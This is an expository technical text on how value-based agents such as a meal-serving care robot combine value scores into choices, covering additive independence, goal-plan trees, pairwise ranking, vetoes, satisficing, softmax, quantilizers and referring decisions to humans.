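The designer can also work out how wrong a score would have to be to change the winner. With desire weighted at 0.7, local pizza on foot leads the frozen meal by 4.1 points. It would lose that lead if its desire score of 20 were about 6 points too high, or if its health score were 41 points too high. If she has time to check only one of these scores with the user, she should check the desire score.

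### When a designer may add the scores

A sensitivity check assumes that the scores should be added. Whether they should be depends on the user's preferences and on how the designer wants to use the totals. Ranking actions requires weaker assumptions about those preferences than measuring how much better one action is than another, or choosing between gambles.

For a ranking, the main requirement is *mutual preferential independence*: the user's preferences within any group of leaves must not depend on the levels of the others. In symbols:

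if (y, z) ≿ (y′, z) for one z, then (y, z\*) ≿ (y′, z\*) for every z\*.

Here y and y′ are sets of levels on the leaves in the group, z and z\* are sets of levels on the remaining leaves, and ≿ means "is at least as good as". The designer could ask the robot's user: "You would pay at most €3 extra for the healthier of two meals that you like equally. Would €3 still be your limit if you disliked both equally?" If his limit changes, his trade-off between wealth and health depends on desire, and a weighted sum may rank some meals wrongly.

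Four leaves form 14 groups, not counting the complete set. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, Keeney and Raiffa show that checking the pairs is enough, so there are six trade-offs to test, each at several levels of the other two leaves.

The economist Gérard Debreu proved in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1960) that when this condition holds, scores exist whose sum ranks all the options as the user does. The proof assumes that at least three leaves affect the user's preferences and that those preferences change smoothly rather than in jumps. With only two leaves, the designer has to check a further condition.

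The theorem doesn't guarantee that the designer has found the right scores. Suppose losing a second €10 hurts the user more than losing the first. A wealth score that falls by one point per euro will then misrank some meals, even if his preferences pass every test. The designer can fix this by making the score fall faster as the cost rises.

Sometimes the size of a difference matters too. An agent may act alone only if its best action leads by a wide margin, and swing weighting asks people how much one improvement is worth compared with another. In these cases, the user's strength of preference for an improvement on one leaf must not depend on the levels of the others. Decision analysts call this *difference independence*. If D(a → b | z) is how much he values moving from level *a* to level *b* on one leaf while the others stay at *z*, the condition is

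D(a → b | z) = D(a → b | z\*) for all z and z\*.

A suitable question is, "If an unhealthy meal and a healthy meal each became much tastier, by the same amount, would one improvement be worth more to you than the other?"

Someone can meet the condition for ranking but not this one. Suppose a user rates meals from 1 to 5 on taste and nutrition, and his satisfaction with a meal is the product of the two ratings. Adding the logarithms of the ratings puts every meal in the right order, because a larger product always has a larger logarithm. But raising taste from 1 to 2 adds one point of satisfaction if nutrition is 1, and five points if it is 5. The sum of logarithms rises by the same amount in both cases, so differences in the sum don't match differences in satisfaction.

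Choosing between gambles requires *additive independence*. The user must care only about the probability of each level on each leaf, not about which levels occur together. With *a* and *b* as two levels of desire, *c* and *d* as two levels of health, and ~ for "is as good as", this means

a coin toss between (a, c) and (b, d) ~ a coin toss between (a, d) and (b, c).

The designer could ask whether someone would rather toss a coin between a delicious, healthy meal and a dull, unhealthy one, or between a delicious, unhealthy meal and a dull, healthy one. Suppose delicious and dull score +20 and +5 for desire, and healthy and unhealthy score +10 and −10 for health. With equal weights, the first toss gives 30 or −5, and the second gives 10 or 15, so both average 12.5. Many people would probably choose the second toss to be sure of getting something good. No weights for desire and health can produce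 that preference, because both tosses offer the same chances on each leaf.

This condition is stronger than preferential independence, and designers can easily overlook it because effect scores often hide uncertainty about the outcome. The robot faces this uncertainty whenever it decides on pizza before it knows the weather.

### Adding at the leaves or choosing a branch

A program could save work by choosing a branch of the tree before it evaluates any action. It would pick the branch with the most weight, then the value with the most weight in that branch, and finally the action that scores best on that value. On the wet morning, a presentable appearance has the highest effective weight, 0.20, so the woman with the nine o'clock meeting would take the taxi.

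The bus has the highest summed utility, but it would never be chosen if one active value alone determined the choice, because it is a compromise that scores best on none of the four. Cycling scores best on exercise, money and emissions, and the taxi scores best on appearance.

An animal needs food, water, warmth and safety from predators, but it can carry out only one action at a time. In *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, Tyrrell (1993) used a simulated environment to test several theories of how animals choose what to do, and listed requirements for a good selection mechanism. One is that the mechanism should make decisions only at the level of actions, not higher up in the hierarchy.

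In one of Tyrrell's illustrations, an animal has a food source with a value of 0.8 to its west, and food and water with values of 0.6 each to its east. Suppose there is also a water hole with a value of 0.8 to the north, and the animal is slightly more hungry than thirsty.

| Direction | Food (weight 1) | Water (weight 0.9) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| North | 0 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
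| East | 0.6 | 0.6 | **1.14** |

If the needs compete first, hunger wins and the animal goes west. If it were a little thirstier, it would go north. It would never go east, even though east has the highest sum unless one need has more than three times the weight of the other.

Choosing a branch first also undervalues actions that serve several needs. Tyrrell notes that the parts of a mechanism devoted to different needs often overlap, so two of them might both use resting. Summing at the level of actions counts both benefits of resting, whereas choosing one need first leaves out the benefit to the other.

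*A Fine-Grained Alternative to the Subsumption Architecture for Mobile Robot Control* (Rosenblatt and Payton, 1989) describes a robot controller in which each behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles or heading for a goal, supports or opposes every possible command to some degree. The controller chooses a command only after combining this support and opposition. It can therefore choose a gentle left turn even if one behaviour most strongly supports a sharp left turn and another most strongly supports going straight on. Tyrrell extended this design, and the extended version did best in his simulated environment.

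*Hierarchy and Sequence vs Full Parallelism in Action Selection* argues the opposite, comparing Tyrrell's extended version with an architecture that attends to only part of its surroundings at a time. It argues that a selective hierarchy is preferable because handling all the available information makes an intelligent system so complex, and it cites biological evidence that animals, including people, don't react to everything around them.

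How much this matters for a value tree depends on how much computation each score takes. A computer can add up 20 hand-set scores for five meals almost instantly, so there is little reason to risk losing a compromise. A language model judging 50 actions on 33 leaves must produce 1,650 scores. A designer can reduce that number by leaving out values with an activation of zero, or leaves on which all the actions would clearly score the same. The program can then add up the scores on the remaining leaves without choosing a branch.

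The villagers in Heidari and colleagues' fishing village choose a value before they choose an action, so they can also miss compromises. An action that serves two values gets no extra credit, even when the two have almost the same priority.

### Scoring whole plans

An agent can also miss the best option by deciding too early in a sequence of steps. To serve a meal, the care robot has to choose it, prepare or fetch it, and serve it. At the first step, pizza adds 20 to desire, the frozen meal adds 10 and toast adds 5, with no effect yet on the other values. A robot that took the best-scoring step would choose pizza, and the later steps would then cost money and harm the user's health. With equal weights, its total would be at most 9. The frozen meal totals 28, but only 10 of those points come from the first step.

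Cranefield and colleagues avoid this by scoring complete paths through a *goal-plan tree*, which shows the robot's goals and the plans for achieving them. Below each goal are the alternative plans, of which the robot needs one. Below each plan are its subgoals, and the robot has to achieve all of them. The program works out the effects as follows:

1. If the designer has attached effects to a plan, the program uses those.
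2. If she hasn't, the plan's effects are the sum of the effects of its subgoals.
3. A goal has the effects of whichever plan the robot chooses for it.
4. If a plan depends on something unknown, such as the weather, the program works out the effects for each possibility and averages them according to their probabilities.

Because of the first rule, the designer should attach effects either to a plan or to its parts, not to both. If she attaches a cost of 20 to the whole plan of getting local pizza and a health benefit to walking, a step within that plan, the program ignores the health benefit.

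The program also has to keep the choices consistent, because a robot that chooses pizza in the first step can't cook a frozen meal in the second. Cranefield and colleagues express these dependencies as constraints and use a standard solver to search for the best combination of choices. The meal problem has 194 variables and 370 constraints, and the solver took about 0.23 seconds.

Averaging over the weather doesn't distort a weighted sum. With equal weights, local pizza scores 9 on foot and 2 by car, and the averaged effects give 5.5, the average of the two scores. But Cranefield and colleagues square each value's shortfall after averaging, which understates the risk. Suppose health is at 50 with a target of 100. Fetching pizza leaves a shortfall of 51 in good weather and 55 in bad weather, and the average of the two squares is 2,813. The robot instead squares the average shortfall, 53, and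 gets 2,809. The difference is only 4 here, but it would be 289 if the effects on health were +14 and −20, which also average −3. A designer who wants the robot to avoid such risks can have it square the shortfalls before averaging them.

*Bridging Values and Behavior* describes ValuePlanner, a household agent that decides what to do when nobody has given it a task. Its plans can serve several goals, so it might tidy a room, eat and then read. The formula for a plan's total gain is

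ΔV(τ) = Σₜ w · ΔVₜ(aₜ | sₜ, hₜ₋₁).

The plan τ is a sequence of actions. For the action aₜ at step *t*, ΔVₜ is a list of seven numbers, one for the change in each value. These changes depend on the current state sₜ and on what the agent has already done, hₜ₋₁. The list *w* contains the agent's long-term weights. The program multiplies each change by its weight, adds up the results for each step, and then adds up the step totals. Since the changes don't depend on the weights, a designer can change only *w* to see how a different personality would rank the same plans.

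A sum over steps could reward an agent for repeating itself. Suppose that wiping a dirty table gains 6 points for stewardship, the value of looking after one's surroundings, and reading a book gains 5 for achievement. Stewardship has a weight of 0.5 and achievement 0.8. If every wipe counted in full, wiping the table three times would score 9, while wiping it once and then reading would score only 7. ValuePlanner therefore assumes diminishing returns. If the second and third wipes gain 1 and 0 points, wiping three times scores only 3.5, so wiping once and then reading ranks higher.

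The formula doesn't specify how quickly the gains from similar actions shrink, so a language model judges this. It decides whether two actions are similar based on their names, the objects involved and their effects. This lets it recognize that wiping two different tables isn't repetition, which a fixed rule might miss. It scores each step from −10 to +10 on each value, counting only the improvement over what earlier steps have achieved. The ranking therefore depends on how consistently the model judges similarity. If it gave the second wipe 5 points one day and 1 the next, the same plan would have two different totals.

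Gains also depend on the order of the steps. Reading in a dark room contributes less to enrichment (the quality of an experience) than reading with the light on. Suppose reading gains 2 in the dark and 6 in the light, and switching on the light gains nothing by itself. The agent then gains 6 if it switches on the light before reading and 2 if it does so afterwards. Scoring each action separately and adding up the scores would give both orders the same total.

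Even with diminishing returns, the formula doesn't penalize time, so any extra step with a positive gain raises the total. A plan that takes all day can therefore outscore a better one that takes an hour. The planner's instructions ask for efficient plans, but a designer who compares totals should use plans that cover the same period or subtract a penalty for each hour.

The seven values also overlap. Tidiness appears in the definitions of three of them: an orderly environment under environmental security, a clean and organized home under stewardship, and tidying a space before relaxing in it under enrichment. If the weights are equal and tidying gains 4 points on each of these values, it outscores a hobby that gains 10 on achievement alone. *Bridging Values and Behavior* reports a strong positive correlation between the gains for environmental security and stewardship. It presents this as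 a natural synergy between the values, but the agent could also be counting the same benefit under both.

In ValuePlanner, one language model proposes a plan, and another criticizes it and suggests changes that would raise the weighted total. The meal robot's solver searches every possible plan, but ValuePlanner picks the best of those its models generate. The models' instructions also describe a whole plan's gain on each value as a score from 0 to 10, which can't represent a net loss, although the evaluator can give a step a negative score. Using the same scale for planning and evaluation would prevent this mismatch.

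### Comparing actions in pairs

ValuePilot, the system for household decisions by Luo and colleagues, ranks actions by comparing them two at a time. It first turns the user's rating *p* of each value, from 0 to 1, into a weight:

p′ = 1/(1 + e^(−10(p − 0.5)))

Converting ratings to weights this way exaggerates differences between moderate ratings. If a user rates safety at 0.6 and curiosity at 0.4, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so safety counts 2.7 times as much as curiosity even though its rating is only 1.5 times as high. Luo and colleagues argue that people tend to choose moderate ratings even when their preferences are strong. But if a user's moderate ratings are accurate, the actions will be ranked using weights that misrepresent his preferences.

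The system then adjusts each effect score ρ, which runs from −1 to +1:

r = 0.3 × (1 − | |ρ| − p′ |) + 0.7ρ

This is the formula that shrinks harms to a user's most important values. For a value rated at 1, p′ is 0.993, so a full benefit and a full harm become

0.3 × 0.993 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.00 and 0.3 × 0.993 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.40.

The part in brackets ignores the sign of ρ, so it adds 0.3 to both scores. An action with no effect stays at about 0. Suppose the user rates safety and fairness at 1 each, and an action fully benefits safety but fully harms fairness. It scores 1.00 − 0.40 = 0.60, so it ranks above doing nothing. With the unadjusted scores, the action and doing nothing would tie at 0.

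The imbalance between benefit and harm depends on the value's rating. For a value rated at 0.5, the adjusted score is 0.15 for no effect, 0.85 for a full benefit and −0.55 for a full harm, so benefit and harm count equally, each changing the score by 0.7. For a value rated at 0, harm counts more than benefit, but this hardly matters because the value has almost no weight.

After multiplying each adjusted score by the situation's multiplier for that value, ValuePilot ranks the actions with PROMETHEE, a method from decision analysis. If *g* is action A's score on a value minus action B's, the strength of the preference for A on that value is

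1/(1 + e^(−g)).

This is 0.5 if the scores are equal and rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. The program multiplies it by the value's weight p′ and adds up the results for all six values. It does the same for A against every other action and takes the average. It then subtracts the average strength of preference for the other actions over A, and ranks the actions by the result.

This procedure gives almost the same ranking as a weighted sum, although it looks very different. For a single value, the preference for A over B minus the preference for B over A is tanh(*g*/2), which is close to *g*/2 when *g* is small.

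| Gap *g* between the scores | ValuePilot's comparison | Straight line, g/2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0997 | 0.1000 | 0.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.245 | 0.250 | 2% |
| 1.02 | 0.470 | 0.510 | 8% |

The largest possible gap is about 1.02, which is not much larger than the one in the last row. This is because the adjusted scores for a full benefit and a full harm differ by 1.4 whatever the user's rating, and the multiplier is at most about 0.73.

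If the comparison were exactly g/2, the order would be identical to that of a weighted sum. Let S(A) be the sum of A's scores times the weights p′, let S̄ be the average of these sums over all the actions, and let *N* be the number of actions. A's final result would then be

N/(2(N − 1)) × (S(A) − S̄).

The fraction and the average are the same for every action, so only S(A) would affect the ranking.

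The slight curve can still change the order of two actions with close scores, because it reduces large gaps more than small ones. Suppose four values have equal weights, A leads B by 1.0 on one of them, and B leads A by 0.32 on each of the other three. The weighted sum puts A ahead by 0.04. In ValuePilot's comparison, A's single lead is worth 0.462 and B's three smaller leads are worth 0.476 together, so B ranks higher. Unlike in a weighted sum, adding a third action can also swap two that are almost tied, because each action's result depends on its comparisons with all the others.

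PROMETHEE can differ more from a weighted sum if the designer chooses another comparison function. For instance, she could have the program ignore gaps below 0.1 and treat all gaps above 0.5 as equally decisive, so that a huge lead on one value would not outweigh smaller losses on several others. ValuePilot's function has no such thresholds. Luo and colleagues found that ValuePilot's rankings matched people's choices better than rankings from multi-attribute utility theory, which normally uses a weighted sum. The comparison function alone is unlikely to explain this, so the two versions probably also differed in their scores or weights.

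## Selection rules that pass over the top-ranked action

A designer may not want an agent simply to take the top-ranked action, because she doesn't trust the totals enough or thinks that no benefit should excuse certain harms. Other selection rules can change which meal the care robot chooses. With a weight of 0.7 for desire and 0.1 for each other value, local pizza on foot scores 12.9, local pizza by car 12.2, chain pizza 12.0, the frozen meal 8.8 and toast 4.4. When it rains, nobody can walk to the pizzeria, so local pizza by car ranks first.

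### Limits and vetoes

A *limit* is the worst effect on a leaf value that the designer will accept, and a *veto* removes every action whose effect falls below it. Vetoes prevent compensation, in which enough enjoyment can outweigh any harm to health. Suppose the robot may not serve a meal with a health effect below −2. On a dry day it still chooses local pizza on foot, which has a health effect of −1. In rain, the remaining pizzas have −5 and toast has −10, so the robot chooses the frozen meal (summed utility 8.8) instead of local pizza by car (12.2). The veto lowers the summed utility by 3.4 points, which is worth showing the user when he decides whether to keep the veto.

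Dill, Pursel and colleagues (2012), in *Design Patterns for the Configuration of Utility-Based AI*, use multiplication to veto options for virtual characters in military training. Several pieces of code each examine one aspect of the situation and return a multiplier for an option's weight. A single multiplier of 0 eliminates the option, however strongly the other factors favour it.

A limit on an action's average effect can give the wrong result when the outcome is uncertain. If the robot has to decide before it knows the weather, the average health effect of local pizza is −3. A limit of −2 rules the pizza out, even though it would pass on a dry day. Loosening the limit to −4 allows it, even though its effect in rain is worse than −4. The robot should check the weather first or apply the limit to each possible outcome.

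A limit on single actions also misses harm that builds up. Pizza on foot passes every evening, but after 30 evenings it has lowered the user's health by 30 points. A limit on the value state, such as never letting health fall below 40, would catch this.

With a weighted sum on fixed scales, the robot chooses the same meal whether it applies a veto before or after ranking, because each meal's total is independent of the others. Filtering first saves work if the check is quick. If a dietitian has to approve each meal, ranking first takes less work, because she can go down the list and stop at the first meal she approves. But if an action's score depends on the other candidates, as in ValuePilot's pairwise comparisons, the program should filter first, because a forbidden action could otherwise change the order of two permitted ones.

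Sometimes no action meets the limit, as when it is raining and the freezer is empty. Dill and colleagues' characters can fall back on a default option, such as waiting, but waiting would leave the robot's user hungry, so the designer has to score doing nothing as well. She could also have the robot break the limit by as little as possible. Both pizzas miss it by 3 points and toast by 8, so the robot would choose between the pizzas and fetch the local one by car. The robot could also ask the user. The designer needs to decide this in advance, because otherwise the program has no rule to follow when no action passes.

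### Priority orders

A *priority order*, also called a lexicographic order, ranks actions by the most important value and uses each later value only to break ties that remain. Words in a dictionary are ordered the same way, with the second letter mattering only if the first letters match. The designer has to rank the values, as the house buyer did by putting costs above fun, but doesn't need to weight them.

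The drawback is that the lower values rarely affect the choice. The robot's four values can be put in 24 orders. On a dry day, toast wins in the 12 that start with wealth or sustainability, and the frozen meal wins in the six that start with health. The second value matters only in the six that start with desire, where the three pizzas tie at 20, and the third and fourth values never matter. Chain pizza wins the tie if wealth comes second, and local pizza on foot wins if health or sustainability does.

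The pizzas tie only because Cranefield and colleagues gave them all the same round number. If the user liked the chain's pizza slightly more, so that it scored 20.1, it would win whenever desire came first.

A designer can give lower-priority values more influence by treating small differences in higher-priority values as ties, but this can make preferences circular. Suppose health comes before desire, and differences of up to 5 points in health count as ties.

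| Meal | Health | Desire |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 10 |

B beats A on desire, C beats B on desire, and A beats C on health. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky reported cycles of this kind in some people's choices between gambles. The designer can avoid the cycle by keeping only the meals within 5 points of the healthiest one and then choosing by desire. This leaves A and B, and B wins on desire.

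Another way to soften the order is to give the first value priority only up to a threshold. If health has priority up to −2 and the meals that reach −2 are ranked by desire, the robot chooses local pizza on foot on a dry day and the frozen meal in rain. The veto led to the same choices, since a limit in effect gives a value priority only until an action is acceptable.

### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term *satisficing* in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956) for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The agent sets an aspiration level, examines the options one by one and takes the first that reaches that level. Simon thought this described people and animals better than maximizing does, because they lack the information and computing power to compare every option. He also suggested that the aspiration level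 rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

With an aspiration level of 8, the robot rejects toast and serves whichever other meal it considers first. If it looks in the freezer before it considers pizza, the user gets the frozen meal, which scores 8.8 on a dry day, 4.1 points less than the best meal. Accepting the lower score may be reasonable if evaluating each meal takes a long time. But if the robot has already calculated all five totals, settling for the frozen meal saves no time.

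*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) sets a minimum score for each value instead of one for the total. The more important a value is to an agent, the higher a consequence must score on it to be acceptable. In the paper's example, someone who cares little about the taste of coffee drinks good and bad coffee alike, while someone who cares a lot refuses the bad coffee. An agent may take an action only if all its consequences are acceptable on every value, so a high score on one value can't make up for missing the minimum on another.

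Suppose the robot's user requires at least 5 for desire, −10 for wealth, 0 for sustainability and −2 for health. Only the frozen meal passes. If he raises his minimum for desire to 15, no meal passes, because every pizza fails on at least one other value. When each value has its own minimum, each value the designer adds makes it more likely that no action will pass.

Wyner and colleagues find their scheme closest to *satisficing consequentialism*, the view that an action is morally permissible if its consequences are good enough, even if they are not the best. Its supporters developed it to answer the objection that always having to do the best is too demanding. The philosopher Ben Bradley replied in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) that such theories can permit someone to prevent a better outcome for no good reason. A robot would do something similar if it threw away a pizza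 it had already fetched and served the frozen meal instead. The objection applies less to Simon's rule when finding a better option takes effort.

The scheme could cause trouble in a care robot in two ways. A consequence that nobody has rated on a value passes automatically, so an unforeseen harm gets through. The basic version also restricts only what an action adds to the world. In one example, the starting situation includes an unacceptable fact, and two plans reach the agent's goal. Both pass, although only one removes the fact. Wyner and colleagues also define stricter actions that remove unacceptable facts, and describe the range of options as running from "liberal" to "totalitarian".

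They implemented the scheme in Prolog and ran it on their own small examples. The scheme doesn't choose between several acceptable plans, a step they leave to future work. A designer could add that step by using the standards to remove unacceptable actions and summed utility to rank the rest.

### Choosing by chance

An agent that always takes the top-ranked action serves the same meal every dry evening and never learns whether the user would have liked another one more than its score suggests. *Softmax* is a common way to add variety. It gives action *a* the probability

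P(a) = e^(U(a)/T) / Σ_b e^(U(b)/T),

where the sum runs over all the candidates *b*, and the temperature *T* controls how random the choice is. With *T* = 2, each meal's exponential, divided by that of local pizza on foot, is 1, 0.70, 0.64, 0.13 and 0.01. These add up to about 2.49, so pizza on foot has a probability of 1/2.49, or 40%. Lowering *T* to 0.5 raises this to 71%.

Softmax depends on the size of the totals as well as their order. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect as halving *T*, which raises the probability of pizza on foot from 40% to 52%. Softmax also gives every candidate some chance of being chosen, however bad it is, so any vetoes must come before the draw. With *T* = 2, the user gets toast about once in 175 dinners.

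Softmax is also vulnerable to errors in the totals, since the more a designer overestimates an action's utility, the more often the agent chooses it. Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* in 2015 for cases in which the utility function may leave something out. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, quotes her example of a program that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

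A quantilizer starts with a *base distribution*, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as an experienced person, would choose each action. It ranks the actions by utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of that probability and picks an action from it at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. The table uses invented habits for the user's human carers.

| Meal | Summed utility | Human carers | Softmax, T = 2 | Quantilizer, q = 0.4 |
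|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local pizza, on foot | 12.9 | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Local pizza, by car | 12.2 | 10% | 28% | 25% |
| Chain pizza | 12.0 | 10% | 26% | 25% |
| Frozen meal | 8.8 | 50% | 5% | 25% |
| Toast | 4.4 | 20% | 0.6% | 0% |

The top 40% of the carers' choices consists of all their pizzas (30%) and a fifth of their frozen meals (10%). Dividing each meal's share by 0.4 gives 25% for each of the four meals.

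The division also explains the rule's safety guarantee. No meal can become more than 1/*q* = 2.5 times as likely as it was with the carers, so the expected amount of any hidden harm is at most 2.5 times as large, whichever meal causes it and however wrong that meal's score is.

Suppose the walk to the pizzeria crosses a dangerous road, and the tree has no leaf for this risk, which is worth −20 points. The average hidden harm is 0.1 × 20 = 2 points for the carers' choices, 0.25 × 20 = 5 points for the quantilizer's, and 20 points for always choosing the top-ranked meal on dry days.

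| Rule | Average summed utility | Hidden harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the carers | 9.0 | 2 | 7.0 |
| Quantilizer | 11.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Always take the top meal | 12.9 | 20 | −7.1 |

The quantilizer avoids most of the damage, but in this case it does slightly worse than copying the carers. It is better than copying only if the gain in real utility exceeds the extra hidden harm, which the designer can't measure. The guarantee also covers only one choice at a time, so small risks still add up over a year of dinners.

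*Explained simply quantilizers*, an online introduction, points out that a designer can adjust the fraction to suit her risk tolerance. With *q* = 0.1, the robot would always choose pizza on foot, as a maximizer would. The introduction also claims that an extreme action is very unlikely because there are many mild actions and few extreme ones. That is true only if the base distribution makes extreme actions rare. A robot that gave equal probability to every plan it could think of would not have this protection.

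### Ranking by class before weight

Game designers sometimes combine a priority order with chance. Dill and colleagues' *dual-utility reasoner* gives each option a rank, which puts it in a class, and a weight, which compares it with others in that class. It chooses in four steps:

1. It removes options with a weight of 0.
2. It keeps only the options with the highest remaining rank.
3. It removes options whose weight is far below the best one's.
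4. It draws from the rest, with probabilities proportional to their weights.

By convention, ordinary behaviour has a rank from −5 to 5, urgent behaviour from 5 to 15, and anything the character must do at once has a rank of 20 or more. In the care robot, serving a meal might have a rank of 0 and responding to a fall a rank of 20. If the user falls, the robot helps him, however well the meals score. Otherwise it draws a meal at random, using the meals' totals as weights. If the robot first excludes meals with less than half the best weight, toast drops out, and among the other four, pizza on foot has a 28% chance of being chosen and the frozen meal 19%.

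In *Dual-Utility Reasoning* (a chapter in *Game AI Pro 2*, 2015), Dill prefers utility-based methods to purely yes-or-no ones because they account better for the details of a situation. But the ranks bring back some of the rigidity of a priority order, since no weight can move an option to a higher rank. An option usually takes the highest rank that any of its pieces of code returns, so one faulty piece can rank it above all the other options.

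A designer can't always use summed utilities as weights either. If all four of the robot's values have a weight of 1, chain pizza has a total of 0, and the first step would remove it as if it had been vetoed. A negative total would make the probabilities meaningless. Using the exponentials from softmax as the weights avoids both problems.

The third step is meant to prevent choices that look foolish, but it can remove options that matter as a group. If one option has a weight of 80 and 40 others have a weight of 1 each, the 40 together should be chosen in a third of the draws. But a cut-off at 20% of the highest weight eliminates them all. Dill and colleagues therefore let the designer set the cut-off separately for each decision.

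### Staying with a choice

An agent that keeps recalculating its totals may switch back and forth between actions. Suppose it is raining and the robot is driving to the local pizzeria when it learns that the price has gone up. The wealth score of local pizza by car falls from −20 to −23, which lowers the action's total from 12.2 to 11.9, just below the 12.0 of chain pizza. The robot turns around, and if a discount restores the old price, it turns around again. A *switching margin* prevents this by letting the agent change its action only if the new one leads by more than a fixed amount. With a margin of 0.5, the robot keeps driving to the local pizzeria.

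Dill and colleagues use ranks for the same purpose. One of their characters is a woman who shouts at soldiers searching her house. If they aim their weapons at her, a plea for her life gets a rank of 10, and she stops shouting. If they then lower their weapons, the plea has a rank of 7 until she finishes it. Shouting has a rank of 0, so she won't go back to it halfway through the plea, but a new event with a rank of 10 can still interrupt her. For actions the character should complete, such as fleeing, Dill and colleagues raise the rank once the action begins, for example from 12 to 14. They also need a rule that removes an action when it is finished, so the character doesn't get stuck in it.

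The drawback of a margin is that the choice depends on what the agent was already doing. If chain pizza leads by 0.4, a robot at home orders it, while one on its way to the local pizzeria keeps going. The designer should set the margin close to the normal fluctuation in the difference between totals, because a much larger margin would make the robot ignore real improvements.

Some persistence doesn't need a special rule. If the robot has already paid for the local pizza and can't get the money back, the cost is the same whether or not it collects the pizza, so the wealth score can be left out. This raises the total for continuing from 12.2 to 14.2, while chain pizza stays at 12.0. The totals should also include the drawbacks of turning around, such as fuel use and a later dinner. A designer who includes these needs a margin only for random fluctuations.

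### Norms, goals and feasibility

Filtering actions by values may leave several to choose from. In Heidari and colleagues' fishing village, the modeller then decides how many further filters to use, which can include norms, goals and plans, and how they work. Heidari and colleagues think that people usually consult their values explicitly only in larger decisions, such as moving house or changing jobs, and that goals and norms govern most daily behaviour.

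If the care robot filters by desire first, the three pizzas remain. It then applies a norm of supporting local shops, which removes chain pizza without the robot having to decide how many points the norm is worth. Rain rules out the pizza on foot, leaving local pizza by car.

Applying the filters in the wrong order can leave an agent with no action. If the robot keeps only meals that improve health, the frozen meal is the only one left. If the freezer then turns out to be empty, the robot has nothing to serve, although getting pizza on foot would have done little harm. Checking feasibility first avoids this, and Heidari and colleagues' agents start with the actions whose preconditions hold. A norm can also remove the last action that passed the value filter. The agent then needs a rule for whether to break the norm or go back to its next most urgent value.

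### Referring the choice to someone else

An agent may also be able to rank the actions but have no authority to choose between them. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes *value-aligned operational design domains* for self-driving vehicles. An ordinary operational design domain states the conditions in which a vehicle can drive safely, such as the roads and weather. The value-aligned version also states which goals the vehicle may decide by itself to sacrifice for other goals, and when it must hand the decision to someone else.

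In one example, a car on a motorway may trade off lower emissions, a shorter journey and smoother traffic. It can enter the domain only if it doesn't plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. The driver has accepted a journey up to 20% longer. If the car predicts with 85% confidence that the journey will exceed that limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it predicts with 70% confidence that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands control to the driver. The gap between 60 seconds for entering and 30 for leaving works like a switching margin, because it stops the car from repeatedly taking and giving up control.

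The person who should decide may not respond in time, so Rakow and colleagues have the vehicle estimate the last moment at which an answer would still be useful and prepare a fallback manoeuvre that limits harm. The vehicle also has to explain the conflict in terms the recipient understands. Rakow and colleagues describe this architecture but report no tests of it. They leave open how often a vehicle may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned, although they suggest approximate rules, such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance travelled.

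The care robot's designer might allow trade-offs among desire, wealth and sustainability but require the user's permission for any meal that breaks the health limit. If it was raining and the freezer was empty, the robot would ask him. If he hadn't answered by seven o'clock, it would fetch the pizza by car.

A designer could also have the system refer close decisions to the user, but a small gap in the totals doesn't reliably show that a choice matters. Local pizza by car scores only 0.2 more than chain pizza, and the user may not care which he gets. If the system often asks him such questions, he might start agreeing without reading them. Rakow and colleagues' method avoids this by referring decisions according to the kind of conflict and the limits the driver has set.

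### Reasons inside and outside the sum

When a rule passes over the top-ranked action, the sum may have been wrong. For example, the veto on health leads to the same choices as a higher weight on health. If that weight were 0.4 instead of 0.1 and the others stayed the same, local pizza on foot would rank first on dry days, with a summed utility of 12.6. In rain, the frozen meal would rank first with 11.8, against 10.7 for local pizza by car.

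The designer can tell a veto from a weight that is too low by asking the user about a case with more at stake. On his birthday, local pizza might have a desire score of 30 instead of 20. With the higher weight on health, pizza by car would then score 17.7 and win even in rain, whereas with the veto he would still get the frozen meal. If he would rather have the pizza, the designer should raise the weight and drop the veto.

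The woman with the nine o'clock meeting rejected the bus because she never risks being late to a client. Her tree has no leaf for punctuality. Suppose she adds one and being late scores −10. A bus that is late one morning in five then averages −2 on punctuality. With an effective weight of 0.3 for punctuality, the bus drops from 0.9 to 0.3 and the taxi wins with 0.4, so she doesn't need her rule that morning. If the bus were late only one morning in a hundred, it would score 0.87 and win, but her rule would still forbid it. If she would take that bus, her rule was a rough substitute for the missing leaf.

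These cases support putting everything into the utilities. The designer can then see how much each reason changes an action's utility and apply it consistently. Separate rules can contradict each other, for example by making the user pay €10 to avoid a small risk to his health while forbidding him to spend €5 to avoid the same risk elsewhere. Weighing money against health risk in one sum would give him more safety for the same money.

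The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) that some reasons aren't weighed against others. An *exclusionary reason* is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, Ann has until midnight to accept an investment offer but is too tired to trust her judgment, so she turns it down without considering its merits. Her tiredness isn't a drawback of the investment, so it would be strange to lower the offer's score because of it.

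Some exclusionary reasons fit into the general formula. Suppose the robot's user has promised his doctor to choose his meals without regard to what he feels like eating. The designer can remove that reason from the sum by setting the activation of desire to zero, which leaves the frozen meal with 1.8, toast with 0.9 and every pizza below zero. A veto would instead remove an action. Stephen Perry later suggested that such reasons can also reduce the weight of other reasons without excluding them, which would correspond to an activation between 0 and 1.

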